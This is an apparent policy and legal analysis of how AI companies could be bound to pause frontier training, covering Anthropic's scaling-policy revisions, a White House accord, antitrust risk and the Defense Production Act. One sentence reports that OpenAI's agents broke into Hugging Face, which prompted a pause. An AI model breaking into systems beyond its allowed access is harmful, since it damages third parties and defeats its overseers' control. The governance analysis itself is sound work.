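Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, once contained a much stronger commitment. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as capabilities became more dangerous. It stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety work fell behind (PC Gamer). The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

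Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but made many of the rules around it more flexible. For example, Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also disclosed some small breaches of the first version, including a set of evaluations finished three days late (Anthropic (2026)). Two revisions in 2025 adjusted the capability thresholds and narrowed the threats that one security standard had to cover.

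Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old policy. The company told Business Insider that it was giving up its promise to stop building larger models, or to hold back their release, when development outpaced its safety measures. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

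The July 2026 version argues more fully that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, those others would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states of the recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

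Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic would delay until its own were at least as good.

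Anthropic decides whether either situation has arisen, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure. The first looks unlikely at present because, as Yeni Şafak notes, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. The policy also allows the company to pause in any other circumstances but does not commit it to doing so.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed version 3.0 broke the company's commitments. They have a point about trust, because a promise to pause when safety falls behind matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping it. The legal case is much weaker, because Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it announced the change openly. Someone who had relied on the old promise would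 also need to show what they had lost.

The procedure for changing the policy is entirely internal. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could announce the end of a promise and stop keeping it the same day. The trust cannot veto the text, though it could later replace the directors it elects. The policy went through nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026.

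Breaking Anthropic's scaling policy does not necessarily violate SB 53, because the company handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). If he is right, the law would do little to stop Anthropic from training a dangerous model and using it internally. Anthropic could still violate SB 53 by making a misleading statement, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk.

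### One signature on the annex

Suppose the chief executive of an American AI company signs the annex to the example pause, promising to "comply" with it for 180 days, without a vote by her board.

Her title alone might not be enough to commit the company. The officials negotiating with her would know how much a halt could cost, and they could easily have asked for a board resolution. But if the directors read about the annex the next morning and let the company cancel its planned runs because of it, their conduct would probably count as approval.

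The word "comply" causes more trouble because the two pages say what "neither country will permit", and so impose duties only on governments. The company could argue that it agreed only to obey whatever order the US government issued. Even if a court read the annex as a promise not to train, it would look for what the company received in return, and the annex doesn't mention anything.

Deception laws can penalize a company for lying about a pause, but they leave it largely free to end one publicly. Suppose the board decides on day 60 to leave the pause. If the company announces this and starts a run above the limit, deception law gives little basis for a suit, because the company has misled nobody about what it is doing. If it starts the run secretly and keeps telling customers that it is pausing, California could sue at once, and investors could sue if the share price fell when the truth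 came out.

A better annex would be a contract with the US government:

> The company's board has approved this agreement. For 180 days from signature, the company will not begin or continue any training run of more than 10^27 operations, in any country. In return, the Commerce Department will test the company's next model within 30 days of receiving it. The Department may ask a court to order the company to keep this promise.

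The promise covers foreign data centres and training runs already under way, whereas the two pages leave unclear whether these are included. In return, the company benefits from the tests. The company should check that the official who signs has actual authority to make the contract, because apparent authority does not bind the US government.

A judge would still decide whether to grant an order, but courts are more willing to forbid an act than to supervise a complicated task. In 1852 an English court would not make the opera singer Johanna Wagner perform at the theatre that had hired her, but it did stop her from singing anywhere else. An order not to train would also simply forbid an act. If the company ignored it, the judge could impose daily fines for contempt of court.

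The board would probably want the right to withdraw if China resumed training, and it might refuse to sign unless its main competitors accepted the same limit. The government could write that condition into each company's contract, but competition law would then be relevant.

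## Joint commitments among companies

A board that will pause only if its rivals do needs a joint promise from all of them. Six AI companies made a joint promise on 29 September 2026, when their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is the most recent evidence of what these companies will promise jointly and in what words, though it does not include a pause.

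### Who signed the White House Accord

Five of the six signatories were chief executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at its developer conference that day. The Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder, the head of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

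The one-page text, most of which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes, describes four layers of controls and audits for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
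3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

Only a company's board can set up a board committee, so the fourth layer depended on directors, most of whom were not at the White House.

The document's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but in its main sentence the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement the layers. They use "will" when they promise to meet regularly and establish standards. The firmest statement about the layers is at the end, where each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. Anyone trying to enforce the accord would start with that sentence, but it sets no date or measure of success.

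Trump called the accord "morally binding", but American courts generally don't enforce a promise that rests only on a moral duty. In 1825 a Massachusetts court refused to make a father keep his written promise to pay a stranger who had nursed his sick adult son. Trump's phrase could help a company that wanted to escape the accord, because a sign that the parties intended no legal consequences can prevent a contract from forming. Even if the accord isn't a contract, a company that falsely told customers it had hired an outside auditor could face a deception suit.

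The president's signature commits the US government to very little. The quoted text assigns no task to any agency, and the accord is neither a statute nor an executive order. The president may have been hinting that the companies could coordinate despite competition law, since they promised to hold regular meetings and Amodei had asked for permission to coordinate with rivals. But such a hint would not protect them in court. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, although they argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved it. Congress had provided a formal procedure for immunity, and the companies had not used it.

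Nothing in the accord slows development, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. A company could adopt all four layers and start its largest training run the same week. Amodei had called for pacing 17 days before the accord, but Trump has rejected a slowdown because he wants to keep the American lead over China, Business Standard reported.

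### What an enforceable agreement looks like

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin applies these tests to the accord and finds that it meets none. He writes that a government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove statements containing those words false.

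He also thinks the accord leaves the companies' incentives unchanged. Moving staff and computing power from capability to safety makes business sense only if an extra dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025.

CFIUS can get firm promises from companies because they need its approval for deals. It can make approval conditional on a "risk mitigation agreement", or recommend that the president block the deal, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. It can also punish breaches, and in 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for violating the agreement that had allowed its merger with Sprint. An AI company needs no approval to start a training run, so the government has less leverage. It does have some bargaining power over new data centres, which require permits. The government could make a halt a condition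 of using federal land, for example, though this would not affect existing data centres.

Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. Amodei told reporters it was "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law. The outside auditor is probably the most useful part for a pause, because a company would find it harder to hide a forbidden training run from someone who already had access to its systems. But the accord has no common auditor or testing method, and it doesn't define "robust internal controls" or "alignment".

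The companies have since accepted some deadlines. They met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place and "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. This partly answers Martin, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. It is still unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

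### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the accord closely resembles the voluntary commitments President Biden announced in 2023. Seven companies made those commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. Amazon and Microsoft were in the first group but did not sign the 2026 accord. The companies promised to test models before release, with outside help, to share information about risks, and to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.

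In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good but undisclosed security, so the scores measure openness as well as conduct. Still, a promise that outsiders can't check is of little use to a rival deciding whether to hold back.

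Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with the executive order that Trump later revoked. Sanger thinks the 2026 accord goes further than the 2023 pledge in one respect, because the companies agreed to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm. This seems to overstate the accord, since the text only requires an outside auditor or evaluator and does not mention embedding one.

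The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came much closer to a pause. Each company promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. The original 16 included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, and four others joined later.

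This was a conditional pause, but each company both set its own threshold and judged whether it had crossed it. The companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and about a dozen had done so by that spring. xAI published only a draft, then missed its deadline for a final version. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published detailed safety information. Google said it was honouring its promises. Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause in February 2026. Under the Seoul text, the other signatories had no way to hold it to the joint commitment.

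### What the employees signed

The July 2026 employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, has far more signatures than any of these pledges, but it does not commit any company. The employees signed for themselves, and no company had led the public to think that its researchers could promise a slowdown on its behalf. The employees also made no promises of their own, but acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to act.

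Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that lawyers for a group of AI subscribers nevertheless cite the statement as an early step in an illegal agreement among the companies. This part of their case looks weak. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that people may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition, without violating antitrust law. Rivals therefore face much less legal risk in lobbying together for a compulsory pause than in agreeing on a private one.

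### Why a joint pause is riskier

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It does not apply to a company that pauses alone, because the company has made no agreement with anyone. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and work on its next Astra model after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It could do this without antitrust risk. If OpenAI and Google had promised each other to pause the same work, a court would have had to decide whether the promise was legal.

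Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means that the companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. An agreement among rivals not to produce something is usually illegal per se, according to *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*. Holland & Knight warn that a court could view a pacing agreement as a restriction on output or innovation.

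Governments have pursued companies for jointly holding back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting the conspiracy and accepted a ban on such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would have a more sympathetic case, because they would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous rather than one that made their products safer for the public, but they would still be agreeing not to compete on development.

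The companies could reasonably argue for the rule of reason, because customers do not buy training runs, existing models would stay on sale, and the halt would end on a fixed date. But even under that rule, they would struggle to use safety as a defence. An American engineers' society banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not allow rivals to defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument for a joint AI pause is very similar: competition makes companies train models before they can control them.

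Companies could argue that safety benefits competition because customers will buy more AI if they trust it, or because a disaster at one laboratory would damage the whole market. Some Supreme Court opinions have also been more lenient towards professions that regulate themselves, including engineers. But a plaintiff could reply that the companies had less restrictive options, such as joint testing standards. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may also not be customers, and courts do not normally count a benefit to people who are not customers as a benefit to competition.

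Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that would restrict competition less than a fixed halt. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it and other developers would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. According to Lawfare, the antitrust risk depends on how firm the commitment is. The risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure. A contract that obliges the other companies to stop is riskier, but more useful to a board that will not let its company stop alone.

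Under US antitrust law, private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can also sue. In a criminal case, a company can be fined up to $100 million and an executive can be imprisoned for up to ten years, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for price fixing and similar cartel conduct.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on 18 September 2026, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three companies responded publicly. They argue that the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

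Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. The executives' public replies to the essay are weak evidence of an agreement, because the only firm promise in them was Altman's about outside evaluators. The companies' private contacts may give plaintiffs stronger evidence. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, though working together on safety is not an agreement to slow down.

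In November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. The ruling decides which companies defend the case together, but not whether they broke the law. In October, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the accord's regular meetings may also attract antitrust claims.

### Three lawful routes

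A statute offers companies the best protection from antitrust liability. If Congress ordered all frontier companies to halt development, they would not need to agree among themselves. Congress could also leave the halt voluntary and exempt it from antitrust law. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown.

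The narrower laws don't fit a pause well. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge some joint research projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a project pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. But the act does not protect most agreements that restrict a member's other research, as a pause would. A bipartisan bill described by Just Security, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect companies that work together on security risks. These include adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on the outputs of another company's model to copy its abilities. Sharing warnings about such attacks is very different from agreeing to stop training.

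Agency clearance is quicker to request but gives weaker protection. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. During the pandemic in 2020, the department promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. But a favourable letter does not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, and the department can change its mind.

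Companies also have less official guidance than before. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on a replacement only in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity lets companies share technical information about threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development.

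Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new rivals. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law allowed for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Altman also said OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin. These statements mostly concern safety cooperation in general, and a joint pause would be much harder to defend than a shared test.

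### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Congress has already created a procedure for agreements among competitors that the government wants for national defence. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, section 708 is permanent, so the authority is in force in late 2026. It works in five steps:

1. The president finds that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to the national defence. He can then consult companies about an agreement, or delegate this to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
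2. The official consults the attorney general and the FTC chair at least ten days before approaching the companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to go ahead.
3. The government announces each meeting at least seven days in advance. A federal official chairs it, and the government keeps a full transcript.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve its purpose, and that it could not be achieved without an agreement.
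5. The government publishes the agreement, which can last up to five years before it needs renewal.

A company that follows the agreement and the rules can then use its compliance as a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones. It has to prove that its actions were part of the agreement. The section also offers a defence to some breach-of-contract claims, which could help a company whose halt delayed a model it had promised to a customer.

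The government used section 708 during the pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate how they made and distributed protective equipment. Trump delegated the power on 27 March 2020, and the suppliers' agreement took effect 143 days later, on 17 August. Shipping companies have older agreements to provide vessels in a war.

An agreement to produce less would be new. The section covers agreements that "help provide for the national defense", and the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A president could argue that AI agents capable of breaking into other companies' systems threaten both. The attorney general would also need to explain why separate pauses would not be enough, and could cite the employees' statement about competitive pressure. A court might still doubt that Congress meant the section to cover a halt to research. The larger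 obstacle for now is political, because a president who rejects a slowdown is unlikely to sponsor an agreement to bring one about.

### The annex as a joint promise

If the chief executives signed the annex to the example pause as a promise to one another, without US government sponsorship, antitrust plaintiffs could prove the agreement by producing the signed page. The agreement would hold every signatory to the same limit for 180 days. A court could well find it illegal per se, and an order against it could end the pause. The companies also could not safely rely on the agreement, because a court would be unlikely to enforce an illegal agreement against a company that resumed training on, say, day 60.

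The companies would answer that they were only helping to carry out what the two governments had agreed. A similar arrangement for steel suggests relying on this defense would be risky. In 1968 Japanese and European steelmakers, after talks with the State Department, wrote to the secretary of state promising to limit their exports to the United States. A consumer group sued, and in 1973 a federal judge declared that the president could not exempt the arrangement from antitrust law. An appeals court later set the declaration aside because the plaintiffs had dropped their antitrust claim. But Congress took the risk seriously enough to protect the steelmakers from antitrust liability in the Trade Act of 1974.

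The government could instead sign a separate contract with each company. This would carry less antitrust risk if each company decided alone, but the risk would return if each contract took effect only once the main rivals had signed too. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had accepted the same terms from a cinema chain, each knowing that the chain had made the same proposal to the others. The distributors did not need to have spoken to one another. A court might treat a government agency differently from a cinema chain, but the agency would still need legal authority to organise the arrangement.

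With section 708, the annex would have a good chance of surviving an antitrust suit. The government would have to start early, though. If it began on the day the pause was signed and took as long as it did in 2020, only 37 of the 180 days would be left. The text could read:

> This annex is a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It takes effect when the Attorney General has made the required finding and the government has published it. Each company will then observe the limit on training runs until the pause ends. Companies will report their runs to the Commerce Department and not to one another. Each company will continue to set its own prices and choose its own customers and products.

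Reporting only to the government keeps rivals from learning one another's plans, which the plaintiffs could otherwise use as another argument. Section 708 gives companies an antitrust defence but does not require them to stay in the agreement. To keep them in, the Commerce Department would need a contract with each company that a court could enforce. The defence applies only in American courts, so the European Commission could still investigate a halt that affected customers in Europe.
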